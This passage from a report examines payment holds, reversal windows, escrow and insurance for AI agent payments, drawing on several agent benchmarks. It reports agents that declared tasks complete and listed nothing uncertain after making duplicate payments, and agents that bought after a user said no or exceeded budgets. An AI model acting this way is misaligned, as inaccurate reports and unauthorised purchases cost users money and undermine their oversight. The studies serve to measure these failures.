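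Some mistakes take much longer to find. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026) reports that a typical workplace fraud lasted 12 months before detection. If detection times follow an exponential curve with that median, a 60-day window would catch about 11% of cases. People hide workplace fraud, whereas an agent's mistake usually leaves a receipt. But a small wrong charge that recurs every month could go unnoticed for just as long. If nobody ever notices a fifth of mistakes, no window can catch more than 80%.

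Cancelling also takes time. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a blockchain holds an agent's $50,000 trade for 64 blocks, and the owner's order revoking the agent's authority takes about 20 blocks to become final. An order sent at block 5 stops the trade, because it is final by about block 25, but one sent at block 50 may come too late, even though 14 blocks of the hold remain. The time the owner has to act is the length of the hold minus the time a cancellation needs, or about 44 blocks here.

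### When one fault makes many payments

An agent can repeat a mistake until someone stops it. Suppose an agent that reorders office supplies makes 200 faulty $40 payments a day, and nobody notices for seven days. By then it has made 1,400 payments worth $56,000. With a 24-hour hold, the owner can cancel the last 200 payments, worth $8,000. With a one-hour hold, the owner can cancel only about eight. A 60-day right of reversal would cover all 1,400 if the owner had valid grounds.

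Stopping the agent does not stop payments it has already sent. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the payment may still be in the provider's queue and go through minutes later. The owner of the office agent has to stop new orders and separately cancel the ones in progress.

Many small errors can be harder to undo than one large error of the same total, because each dispute has a fixed cost. Sharma puts the cost of passing a payment problem to a human analyst at $18. At that price, 1,400 disputes over $40 each would cost $25,200, or 45% of the money at stake. If the owner has a 40% chance of winning each dispute, a claim is worth $16 on average, which is less than the $18 cost, so it isn't worth filing. At the same odds, a claim on a single $56,000 payment would be worth $22,400.

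#### Exhausting the reviewers

The problem is worse when many users' agents share a fault, for example after a bad software update. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one wrong payment in the same hour, and a bank holds all the payments for an hour so that staff can review them. If each review takes six minutes, the median that Zeimarani and colleagues assumed, six reviewers can check about 60 payments before the hold ends.

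Their simulation shows how quickly a hold can fail for this reason. In Brazil, a bank can hold a suspicious outgoing payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the payment then goes through if no one has reviewed it. Under one screening rule, 2% of alerts expired unreviewed when the bank scheduled its six reviewers to match the flow of payments. Spreading the same hours evenly over the day raised the figure to 52%, and halving the team raised it to 77%. The three screening rules stopped 32% to 57% of the stolen value before settlement at the normal level of fraud, but only 9% to 16% when there was five times as much. The simulation used assumed review times and accuracy, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

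A bank could cancel unreviewed payments instead of releasing them. That would stop the faulty payments, but when there are too many alerts to review, it would stop many correct ones too. Reviewers under pressure may also approve payments without checking them properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this wider problem "oversight saturation" and attributes it partly to fatigue from repeated approval requests and too much trust in automated output.

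One advantage of a shared fault is that somebody is likely to notice it early. If 200 users receive a wrong payment confirmation at the same moment and each would take seven days on average to notice, the first will notice after about 50 minutes on average, and there is a 70% chance that at least one notices within an hour. A one-hour hold could then protect all 200 users, but only if the first report reaches someone who can recognise the pattern and cancel every affected payment at once. If each user must cancel separately, the hold catches only 0.6% of the errors.

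### When a delay is worth its cost

To weigh the saving against the delay to correct payments, let p be the share of payments that are wrong and c the cost of delaying one payment. A hold breaks even when:

p × L × F(W) = c

Suppose 1 in 200 of an agent's $400 bookings is wrong, and an hour's wait costs 10 cents on average because the hotel may sell the room or raise its price. If the mistakes are caught by a person who takes seven days on average to notice them, a one-hour hold saves 1.2 cents per booking, which is less than it costs. With the ten-minute automatic check, it saves about $2. The hold breaks even at an error rate of 4.2% with the person and 0.025%, or one error in 4,000 bookings, with the automatic check.

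The best hold lasts until one more minute would cost as much as it saves. If waiting costs k per hour and detection times are exponential, the best length is m × ln(pL/mk), with m in hours. This gives about 48 minutes for the automatic check. For the person, pL/mk is below 1, so it is best not to hold at all. That result depends on the exponential assumption, because someone who reads their messages every morning might gain a lot from an overnight hold and nothing from a one-hour one.

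The cost of a right of reversal falls first on the seller, who supplies the goods while the buyer can still take the money back. This is a form of credit. A shop that sells $10,000 of goods a day with a 60-day reversal window has $600,000 of past sales open to reversal at any time. Most of those sales will stand, but the shop or its bank needs enough money to cover the ones that don't.

Sharma assumes that goods cost the seller 60% of the sale price and that a dispute adds a $25 fee. On a $40 order, the seller earns $16 if the payment stands and loses $49 if the buyer keeps the goods and reverses it. One reversal cancels the profit from about three good sales. The seller should wait until the payment is final before shipping if the chance of reversal is above 25%. On a $400 order the threshold rises to 38%, because the fee is a smaller share of the price.

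Kahn and Roberds (2002) describe choosing how final to make a payment as weighing the benefits of finality against the costs of erroneous or fraudulent transfers. Finality rules also determine who bears a loss when several parties have extended credit to one another. A longer reversal window moves some of the cost of agents' mistakes from buyers to sellers, who may raise prices or refuse orders from agents.

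### Why banks delay payments to each other

Banks face a different trade-off, between the cost of delay and the cost of having cash ready. *The intraday liquidity management game* (Bech and Garratt, 2003) models this trade-off as a game. *Intraday Liquidity Management* (Bech, 2008) explains a version in which two banks must each pay the other the same amount by the end of the day, through a system that settles every payment individually. A bank that pays first has to borrow from the central bank against collateral, but a bank that waits may be able to pay with the money it receives.

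Suppose the collateral costs $300 for each half-day and a delay until the afternoon costs $100.

| | Bank B pays in the morning | Bank B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A pays in the morning** | A: $300, B: $300 | A: $600, B: $100 |
| **Bank A waits** | A: $100, B: $600 | A: $400, B: $400 |

Each bank does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and pay $400. They would have paid $300 if both had acted in the morning. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever collateral costs more than delay. If delay costs more, both banks act in the morning.

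Some waiting can still help the whole system. De Caux and Brede found in their model that banks should ideally delay some of their non-priority payments, but that banks acting strategically hoard cash, which raises everyone's costs. AI agents may behave similarly. Aldasoro and Desai (2025) found in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* that an AI agent acting as a bank's cash manager held back small payments in case an urgent one arrived.

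These delays do not necessarily give anyone more time to fix mistakes. Bech notes that late settlement leaves less time to recover from an incident before the day ends. If a bank holds a correct payment until 4 pm and the transmission then fails, its staff have lost hours in which they could have repaired it. A deliberate hold on customers' payments could also add to the cash problem, because the receiving banks would get their money later and might have to borrow in the meantime.

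#### What faster settlement gives up

Shortening a settlement lag reduces the chance that one side fails before it pays, which was the main reason for T+1, but it also leaves less time for other work. *"Smart" Settlement*, by Khapko and Zoican, finds that a longer lag gives intermediaries more time to adjust their holdings. A related model, *How Fast Should Trades Settle?*, finds that faster settlement benefits impatient traders but increases the need to borrow.

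*Settlement Speed and Financial Stability* (Capponi and Chang, 2026) extends the trade-off to a network of firms that owe one another money. Faster settlement leaves less time for a shock to hit before everyone has paid, so crises become rarer. It also leaves less time to raise cash or offset debts, so a shock that does hit causes larger losses. The best speed depends on how the firms are connected and how easily they can raise cash.

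T+1 left back offices less time to repair mismatched records but did not take away any right investors had to cancel. In the model, a settlement lag adds to W only if someone can use it to cancel or correct the payment.

### When other agents spend the money first

A hold can fail to prevent a loss if the recipient acts on the money before the payment is final. Suppose a traveller's agent pays a tour company $400, subject to a 24-hour hold. The company's agent detects the incoming payment and immediately spends $300 on a non-refundable hotel room. If the traveller cancels an hour later, they get the full $400 back, but the company has lost $300. The hold has saved the two of them only $100 in total.

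Longer chains make this worse. The hotel's agent might use the $300 to order supplies, and the supplier's agent might order more stock, within minutes. One cancellation could then leave several businesses short of money. The system is tightly coupled again, in Perrow's sense, even though the original payment is still on hold. If every business waits for final payment instead, the delays add up, so five payments in a row with 24-hour holds take five days.

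Banks faced this problem under older systems, which added up the day's payments and settled the net amounts in the evening. If one bank could not pay, the system might have to unwind the others' net positions, which could leave them unable to pay either. According to Bech, this risk led central banks to adopt systems that settle each payment individually and finally. Three central banks had such a system by 1985, and 93 did by the end of 2006.

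In some agent payments, the seller already does the work before the payment is final. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests on a blockchain. According to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), the server verifies the payment, does the work, and then triggers settlement. This resembles authorizing a card and collecting the money later, but no card issuer guarantees the payment, so a server that supplies data before settlement bears the loss if settlement fails.

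A hold protects the whole chain only if recipients cannot spend the money and have no reason to rely on it. This is difficult because a seller that waits for the hold to end may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Why checks before payment are not enough

If a check can find an error, checking the payment before sending it is usually better than delaying it. A spending limit can block a $4,000 booking instantly without delaying correct payments. A delay would add no protection if checks could find every error before payment.

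Some errors become visible only later, because the evidence does not exist yet:

- **The seller fails to deliver.** No check at payment can establish that goods will arrive next week. The International Center for Law & Economics (2023) considers instant, final payments particularly unsuitable when goods arrive after payment and the buyer has no established trust in the seller.
- **An earlier payment has an unknown outcome.** An agent that retries after a timeout may not know whether it is paying twice until the first payment settles.
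- **The payment is part of a pattern.** One $40 order for office supplies looks normal, but 200 in a day do not.
- **The user never stated the condition that matters.** A traveller may recognise the wrong weekend only on seeing the booking.
- **The agent turns out to be compromised.** Its owner may discover this after it has already submitted a trade.

Nguyen and colleagues used more than 30 million card transactions to test whether later evidence improves fraud detection. A fraud check during a payment must finish in about a tenth of a second and can use only that payment and earlier ones. Their model also used the next two transactions on the card and detected fraud better than a similar model that used only past ones. For example, a first payment abroad may look suspicious until several more from the same area suggest that the cardholder is travelling. More than 90% of the compromised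 cards had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, so this evidence was often available before anyone had blocked the card.

The automatic check in the earlier example needs new evidence of this kind to reach 99.8%. If it only repeats the agent's original reasoning ten minutes later, it will probably approve the same mistake. Better checks before payment remove the obvious errors, so fewer errors reach the hold, and those that do probably take longer to notice. If an owner improves those checks, a one-hour hold may no longer be worthwhile, while a longer right of reversal may still be.

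## Experiments with agents that face delayed settlement

A delay gives an AI agent time to find out what happened to a payment, but until it knows, it may ship goods that nobody has paid for or send a payment twice. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents that waited for reliable confirmation lost much less money than those that acted on the first sign of payment, but leading models often repeated requests that were only delayed.

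### A merchant's agent waiting for payment

In Sharma's FinalityBench, an agent handles a merchant's problem orders. For each order it can ship the goods, charge the customer again, refund the money, give up or pass the case to a human analyst. It has eight minutes before the customer cancels.

A hidden log records what really happens to each payment. The agent normally sees only four business systems, which learn about those events through messages:

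- the payment processor, which shows the latest status of each charge
- the ledger, which adds an entry for every message, so a repeated message looks like a second payment
- the order system, which shows whether the order is paid and shipped
- the bank feed, which lists settled money in batches.

The simulation randomly delays, drops, repeats and reorders messages, so the four systems can disagree for minutes. The agent can also query the hidden log directly. The log's answer is always correct, but it is "unknown" until the payment settles or fails.

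In the lost-settlement case, the agent takes over at second 120 and must ship the order by second 600. The charge settles at second 300, but the settlement message never reaches the processor or the order system.

| Second | Processor | Bank feed | Direct query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | Submitted | No payment | Unknown |
| 300 | Submitted | No payment | Settled |
| 360 | Submitted | Payment listed | Settled |

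An agent that only keeps checking the processor will never learn that the money arrived, but one that waits and repeats the direct query can ship soon after second 300, with more than half its time left.

Sharma scores each episode by the money the merchant ends up with. Suppose an order is worth $400 and the goods cost $240. Under the scoring formula:

- Shipping after the payment settles earns $160.
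- Shipping before a payment that then fails loses $240.
- Charging twice and shipping earns $135, because the merchant owes the extra $400 back and pays a $25 dispute fee.

The formula therefore penalizes an unpaid shipment far more than a duplicate charge. It leaves out the harm to the customer, who is $400 short until the merchant returns the money.

#### Pairs that look identical

The 321 tasks include 45 matched pairs. When the agent takes over, both orders in a pair look the same in all four systems, and the direct query returns "unknown" for both. One payment later settles and the other fails. The merchant should ship only the order whose payment settles, but an agent that decides immediately can only guess whether a payment will settle.

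Sharma ran nine hand-written decision rules on every task under five sets of random faults, for a total of 14,445 episodes. The table shows five of the rules. "Loss" is the shortfall against a reference rule that is given the pending payment's outcome in advance.

| Rule | Exactly right | Average loss, all tasks | Average loss, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for confirmation from the direct query | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |
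| Ship at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| Keep checking the business systems | 54.0% | $128.19 | $116.97 |
| Act at random | 21.5% | $258.78 | $252.59 |
| Read the processor once and decide | 14.0% | $298.84 | $226.73 |

On the matched pairs, shipping at the first sign of payment does no better than acting at random. The rule looks good on accuracy alone because most payments settle. It loses an average of $113.07 when the payment settles and $393.99 when it fails.

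The rule that read the processor once had the highest average loss of all nine rules because it was too cautious. It never took an irreversible step too early and lost nothing on the paired orders whose payments failed, but it lost an average of $453.46 on those whose payments settled.

Waiting for confirmation also gave consistent results, with the right answer on the same 85.4% of tasks under all five sets of faults. The rule that kept checking the business systems was right under all five on only 17.4% of tasks, because its answer depended on which messages happened to arrive.

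#### When confirmation comes too late

Most of the confirmation rule's losses came from payments whose outcome arrived after the shipping deadline. It got none of these cases exactly right and lost an average of $245.16 per case. Its largest loss on any task was $1,442.60, made up of the $1,399.60 margin on a $3,499 order, the $25 dispute fee and $18 for an analyst.

The agent can avoid a mistake if the settlement delay ends before the deadline. Otherwise, it has to risk shipping unpaid goods or lose the sale. Slower settlement would therefore help this merchant only if its customers were also willing to wait longer.

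#### Language models on the same task

Sharma also tried five language models on a smaller set of 86 episodes. Rate limits stopped two of them, which left three Gemini models.

| System | Exactly right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rule, same episodes | 93.0% | $6.30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.0% | $13.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 87.2% | $13.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.0% | $82.83 |

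The models used the direct query in 99.6% of episodes. The prompt did not instruct them to prefer it, but it included a strong hint, that a submitted charge has no outcome until the processor produces one. The models took an irreversible step too early in 0.4% of episodes. On the matched pairs, they tended to give up good sales rather than ship unpaid goods.

This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and all three models come from one company. The merchant is simulated, every task involves a single order, and Sharma chose the costs. The confirmation rule still beat every rule that didn't wait for confirmation under all 45 cost combinations Sharma tried.

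The direct query is a bigger limitation because the winning rule avoids the conflicting systems by relying on a source that is never wrong, and a real merchant may not have one. Sharma acknowledges that the results show the value of such a source but do not yet show that an agent can reason well from contradictory evidence.

### When a late request looks like a failed one

The random rule was the only one of Sharma's hand-written rules that ever charged a customer twice, so FinalityBench provides little evidence about how often agents make duplicate payments. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied duplicates directly. Nine models did routine tasks, such as billing customers, sending email and opening support tickets, on six simulated services. Li made some requests time out and then counted how many times each action actually happened.

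Whether agents duplicated an action depended on whether they could find out what had happened to the first request. In one version, the action had succeeded but the reply was lost. The six leading models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. In another version, the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. Agents that checked too early found nothing and tried again, and both requests went through. The same models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

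Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this problem. Suppose a request times out and every check finds nothing. If the request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the job, say after ten minutes. But the request may only be slow and take effect after eleven minutes. The agent sees the same thing in both cases for the first ten minutes, so it also resends the slow request, and the action happens twice. The travel business described earlier, whose hotel payment might still be in a queue, faces the same problem.

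Waiting longer works if the service has a known maximum delay. Li tested this by adding software that blocked a repeated request for a set time before it checked again. The table shows how often every action in the task happened exactly once.

| Safeguard | Late request arrives after 90 seconds | Late request arrives after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% |
| Wait 60 seconds | 43% | 42% |
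| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% |
| Idempotency key on every action | 93% | 94% |

An idempotency key is a reference number that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it, like the old reference number in Sharma's example. In the last row, software also attached the keys automatically. When delays were unpredictable, this method averaged 1.5 simulated minutes per episode, compared with 49.9 for the one-hour wait, and it worked more often.

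Many payment services already accept these keys. In Li's test, the leading models duplicated actions that accepted a key, such as charges, in only 1.5% of episodes in which the original request had taken effect or was about to. The 56% figure therefore overstates the danger for a well-designed payment service. However, a key only catches a repeat of the same request. If an agent forgets that it has booked a hotel and books again, the second payment will normally carry a new key.

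Agents also have to retry with the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models the correct key for a timed-out software task, along with a second key that would not prevent a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 cases when the second key was labelled "Candidate recovery key" in the prompt, and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. It seems safer to have the payment software manage the key than to let the agent choose it.

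Software that retries automatically can duplicate transactions without any decision by the model. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on tasks that included payments. When a confirmation went missing, automatically retrying after any error duplicated 60% of subscription renewals and 35% of wire transfers. Idempotency keys eliminated the duplicates in both tasks.

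### An agent that chooses when to pay

The agents in these tests could not control how long a payment took to go through. Aldasoro and Desai tested one that could. They asked ChatGPT's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager in a system that settles each payment individually. The model had no special training for the job and answered three written scenarios:

1. The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and it may need to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model delayed both small payments.
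2. The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of needing to pay an urgent $10 next. The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 one.
3. The bank must decide how much cash to set aside before the day starts, at a cost of 1.5%. It owes $5 in the first period and will probably owe an urgent $10 in the second, but it has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each. The model set aside $5 and relied on the incoming money for the rest.

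Aldasoro and Desai ran each scenario ten times. The model gave the same answer in all ten runs of the first scenario, nine runs of the second and eight of the third.

Consistent answers can still be poor ones. In the second scenario, sending $1 leaves the bank with $9, so it can't make the urgent payment unless the expected $2 arrives. Sending $2 carries the same risk, and the bank would still have $10 if the money arrived. The model therefore took the same risk of a shortfall as it would have by sending $2, but settled only half as much.

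In the first scenario, the model also delayed the small payments in all ten runs whether the chance of an urgent payment was 50% or 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs even when it was 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai see this as a stable precautionary motive. But the prompt gave no cost for delay, so it is hard to tell whether the model was weighing the risk or holding money back by default.

The model delayed payments to save cash, not to check them, but these delays would also leave time to cancel a mistaken payment, since the money would still be in the bank's own queue. In a separate test that came closer to error correction, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in an online form about cash-management decisions, including one in which a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million suddenly ordered several $50 million transfers. The agent tended to ask for human help when a payment looked like possible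 fraud or an operational problem.

Aldasoro and Desai do not report how often the model caught such cases or how many normal payments it would have stopped. The experiments used no real money, and no other banks reacted to the delays. They show that a general-purpose model can give sensible answers to simple payment problems, but not that it can safely run a payment queue.

### How often purchasing agents make mistakes

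*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) has the best recent figures on agents that spend money. It gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents paid in stablecoins through x402, a protocol for paying per web request, and could not reverse a payment.

The agents failed 175 of 960 runs, or 18%. Some of these failures were wrong answers or faulty expense reports, but 119 runs (12%) contained a payment or budget error. Duplicate payments and payments above the list price were the main causes of failure, with 55 runs each.

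Results varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of 80 tasks, and five of the 12 models made no payment or budget errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro made at least one such error in 35% of its tasks. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

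An average error rate therefore doesn't help someone much in deciding whether their own agent needs a hold. In the earlier example, a one-hour hold with a person checking broke even at an error rate of 4.2%. Several of these models would be far above that rate and several below it, although the right threshold also depends on payment size.

These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary shopping, because about a third of the tasks focused on dishonest sellers. Agents failed 34% of those tasks and 10% of the others. The sums were also tiny. In one task, Sonnet failed for paying $0.001 a second time for the same document, even though it spent less than Opus, which refused to pay again and bought the document elsewhere for $0.010. Each model attempted each task only once, and the researchers' company runs the service the models used.

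Earlier experiments found that agents could also break an explicit spending limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Depending on the model, buyers agreed to a price above their budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. Some buyers with generous budgets revealed their limit, and then accepted when the seller asked for more than the retail price. A payment system could automatically block purchases that exceed the budget, but it would not catch these overpayments because they were within it.

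#### Choosing the wrong product

Many shopping mistakes happen before the payment. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared ways for agents to use online shops. Agents made few errors in tasks that ended in a purchase, and those errors usually came from choosing the wrong version of a product, not from using the checkout incorrectly. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 failed shopping runs by GPT-5 and found that in 27 the agent relied on product features it had not checked.

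*ShopSimulator* (2026) tested Claude 4 Sonnet, now an old model, and found that nearly 80% of its errors at the final purchase step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly said no. Most rights of reversal do not cover these mistakes.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) also recorded whether people could undo an agent's mistakes. OpenAI gave an early web-browsing agent, without its safeguards, 100 everyday tasks such as shopping and managing email, and it made 13 mistakes. A person could easily reverse eight of them within minutes, while the other five were partly irreversible or potentially severe. One of the five was an ordinary purchase, a food delivery order with an incorrect item.

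OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before important actions, and estimated that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 a newer version asked in 94% of such cases, including every financial transaction in the test. The 92% and 94% figures don't measure how often users spotted a mistake before approving the action.

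### Whether agents use a chance to cancel

None of the studies reviewed randomly varied the length of a reversal window or tested whether an agent would notice its own mistaken purchase and cancel it in time. Li varied how long agents had to wait before repeating a request, but not how long they had to cancel one.

Li's results give some reason to doubt that agents would use a cancellation period well on their own. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A user who relied on the agent's report would have had no reason to look for a second charge, however long the reversal window lasted. Comparing receipts automatically would be more useful than asking the agent whether the task went well.

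A direct experiment could give the same agents the same shopping tasks and randomly allow them no time, an hour, a day or 60 days to cancel. Some purchases would contain a mistake that became visible only later, such as the wrong date on a hotel confirmation. The researchers could measure how often the agents looked again, recognised the mistake and cancelled the right purchase. They would also need to count correct purchases the agents cancelled by accident.

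Such an experiment would have to test whether agents became less careful when they knew they could cancel. Li found a similar effect with software described as checking the outcome before allowing an identical retry. GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help in 12% of late-request episodes without this software but only 3% with it. The software could not detect requests that were still in transit, and the model's duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

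## Escrow, holds and insurance designed for agent payments

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 build protection into the payment system, so it doesn't depend on an agent noticing its own mistake. Most of them hold the buyer's money until the seller delivers. That helps if a hotel charges $400 and provides no room, but not if the agent books the wrong weekend and the hotel provides the room as ordered. If the rate is non-refundable, only insurance on the agent's work or a hold that the agent's owner can cancel would protect against that mistake.

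### Why a basic x402 payment is final

x402 revives a dormant web status code, 402 "Payment Required", so that software can pay for something in the same exchange in which it asks for it:

1. The agent requests a resource, such as a weather report.
2. The server answers with the 402 code, a price and a blockchain address.
3. The agent signs an authorization to pay in a stablecoin and repeats the request.
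4. A facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for the seller, checks the signature and submits the transfer. The server supplies the report.

x402's *Exact* describes the basic version, in which the buyer signs for exactly the advertised amount. The transfer settles in about a second, and Coinbase's *FAQ* calls it irreversible once executed. The seller then holds the coins and can refund the buyer only by sending a new payment. Another version, "upto", lets the buyer authorize a maximum and pay only for actual use, but that transfer is also irreversible. Irreversibility matters a lot for a purchase like a hotel room, though hardly at all for a report that costs a tenth of a cent.

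### Restoring the card sequence

In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the e-commerce platform Shopify launched the Commerce Payments Protocol, which recreates the steps of a card payment on a blockchain. A program called an escrow contract sits between buyer and seller and holds the money. An operator, such as a payment company, controls most of the steps.

| Step | Who can start it | What happens to the $400 |
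|---|---|---|
| Authorize | Operator, with the buyer's signature | It moves from the buyer into escrow |
| Capture | Operator, before the authorization expires | It moves from escrow to the hotel |
| Void | Operator, before capture | It returns to the buyer |
| Reclaim | Buyer, after the authorization expires | It returns to the buyer |
| Refund | Operator, before a refund deadline | The hotel or another source pays the buyer back |

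As Shopify explains, the buyer's signature covers the recipient, the maximum amount and the deadlines, so the operator cannot redirect the money or hold it forever.

However, the buyer can't cancel freely while the money is in escrow. Only the operator can void the payment before the authorization expires, and after that the buyer can reclaim only what the operator hasn't captured. The escrow is therefore closer to the sum a card issuer sets aside than to a hold that the payer can cancel. A traveller whose agent books the wrong weekend still has to persuade the hotel or the operator to return the money. Shopify suggests that developers could write operator contracts that give buyers more control, which could include free cancellation.

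### Coordinating the escrow with the hotel

The Commerce Payments Protocol doesn't coordinate the escrow with the hotel's booking system. If the reservation expires first, the traveller's money stays in escrow for a room the hotel has already released. If the escrow expires first, the hotel may confirm the room just as the traveller takes the money back.

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, a draft from August, try to prevent both problems. All three work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in the first deployment. They set three deadlines:

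- *t*ᵢₛₛᵤₑ, the last moment at which the operator's software may confirm the booking
- *t*ₕ, when the buyer can reclaim money that the operator has not captured
- *t*ₑ, when the hotel releases an unconfirmed room.

The deadlines must satisfy *t*ᵢₛₛᵤₑ + M < *t*ₕ ≤ *t*ₑ − δ, where the safety margin is:

M = Ts + Ti + Tf + δ

Ts is the time the operator may take to submit the capture, Ti the time for the capture to enter a block, Tf the time for that block to become final, and δ an allowance for differences between clocks. The draft sets Ts at 60 seconds, Ti at 120 and δ at 30, and M is expected to stay under five minutes. If Tf is 60 seconds, M is 270 seconds, or four and a half minutes.

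Suppose the hotel will hold a room for an hour:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The hotel holds the room until 15:00, and the agent receives a signed $400 offer |
| 14:05:00 | The agent accepts, and the $400 moves into escrow |
| 14:54:00 | Last moment to confirm the booking (*t*ᵢₛₛᵤₑ) |
| 14:58:30 | Even after a last-moment confirmation, the hotel's payment should be final |
| 14:59:30 | The traveller can reclaim any uncaptured money (*t*ₕ) |
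| 15:00:00 | The hotel releases the room if nobody has confirmed it (*t*ₑ) |

If the operator's server fails just after the hotel confirms, the capture may arrive after 14:59:30 and be rejected. The traveller could then take back the $400 and leave the hotel unpaid. Under the draft, the operator must cover that loss because it runs the server and chose the margin.

The operator can confirm the booking and capture the money at 14:06, and normally would, so the hour doesn't give the traveller a cooling-off period. The deadlines mainly protect the hotel, by ensuring that it never confirms a room against money the traveller can withdraw.

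#### Who declares delivery

The operator can capture the money only with evidence of delivery. The type of evidence depends on the purchase, and the agent sees which type applies before it signs.

| Evidence | Time to challenge it | Typical purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The blockchain can verify the result | None | Digital assets |
| The operator's software signs a receipt based on the seller's records | Short, such as 24 hours | Shipped orders, travel |
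| The seller signs a statement | Longer, such as 72 hours | On-site services, invoices |
| The buyer accepts the work, or an arbiter rules on it | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

A hotel booking would use the signed receipt, which proves what the operator's software reported and when, but not that the hotel made the booking. The traveller can check with the hotel and challenge a false receipt, and an arbiter can then order a refund. But the challenge period lasts only a day, so if the stay is months away and the hotel closes before the traveller arrives, it will be long over. Visa's dispute period can run up to 540 days after payment in such a case.

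#### Where refunds come from

After capture, the hotel's cancellation rules determine the refund. By default the traveller has 30 days to get it, or until the hotel's cancellation deadline if that is later. The money comes first from the hotel's account in the system, then from a reserve from its past sales, then from recent sales proceeds that the operator has not yet released, and finally from the operator's pool. For a $400 refund, if the hotel has $250 in its account, $100 in reserve and no unreleased proceeds, the operator pays the last $50.

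To limit that risk, the operator caps each seller's refundable sales and counts every offer towards the cap as soon as it issues the offer. Otherwise, a seller that had used $90,000 of a $100,000 cap could receive a hundred $1,000 offers at once and end up with $190,000 of refundable sales.

This arrangement would improve on a card payment if the agent booked a refundable rate. The traveller could cancel and get the money back without a dispute, even if the hotel had already withdrawn its earnings. If the rate were non-refundable, the traveller would get no refund under the hotel's rules.

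The protocol is still a specification without measured results. Mohammadkhani and colleagues plan to run thousands of simulated bookings with deliberate faults, such as server outages and duplicate messages.

### Insurance when the agent needs the money first

Escrow works if the user can judge the result before releasing the money. But some agents need control of the user's money to do the job, as Hua, Peng and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Trust* (2026). They proposed the Agentic Risk Standard in April.

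Suppose a user pays an agent $2 to exchange $10 into Canadian dollars. Escrow can hold the $2 fee until the Canadian dollars arrive, but not the $10, because the agent has to spend it. If the agent sends the $10 to the wrong account, the user can get the fee back but is still $10 short.

The standard therefore adds insurance for these jobs:

1. An underwriter assesses the job. In this example it asks the user for a $0.20 premium and the company behind the agent for $1 of collateral.
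2. The user pays the premium and the company locks up the collateral. If either refuses, the user can cancel or go ahead without cover.
3. The agent receives the $10. If the user's own software assistant ordered the job, it must approve the release together with either the user or the underwriter.
4. An evaluator compares the result with the signed agreement. If a covered failure occurred, the collateral pays part of the loss and the underwriter pays the rest.

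This could cover the booking for the wrong weekend if the agreement stated the dates and listed a wrong booking as a covered failure. The hotel would keep its $400, and the agent's provider and the insurer would bear the loss. As with the American Express guarantee, the traveller would need to give precise instructions.

#### The simulation

Hua and colleagues tested the insurance in 5,000 simulated jobs. The median job size was about $55, and the average failure rate was 15%. Each user estimated the risk from a noisy sample of 100 past jobs and bought insurance if the expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time when the amount required was negligible, but only 10% of the time when full collateral was required. When a provider refused, half of the users went ahead uninsured.

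The premium equalled the insurer's expected loss after collateral, plus a markup. With no markup, 44.6% of users chose insurance and users' losses fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, 12.6% chose it and losses fell by 24%. The insurer ended $1,412 in debt with no markup, $3,419 ahead with a 10% markup and $9,431 ahead with a 60% markup.

Under the formulas of Hua and colleagues, an insurer that estimates risk perfectly breaks even on average. The insurer in this test did estimate risk perfectly, so its $1,412 debt was bad luck in one run. Hua and colleagues instead conclude that a premium without a markup is too low to cover extreme losses. A real insurer would still need capital or a markup to survive a run like this one.

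Errors in estimating risk did much more damage. In the extreme case, the insurer missed every risk and so charged nothing. About 82% of users took the free cover, and the insurer ended $67,483 in debt.

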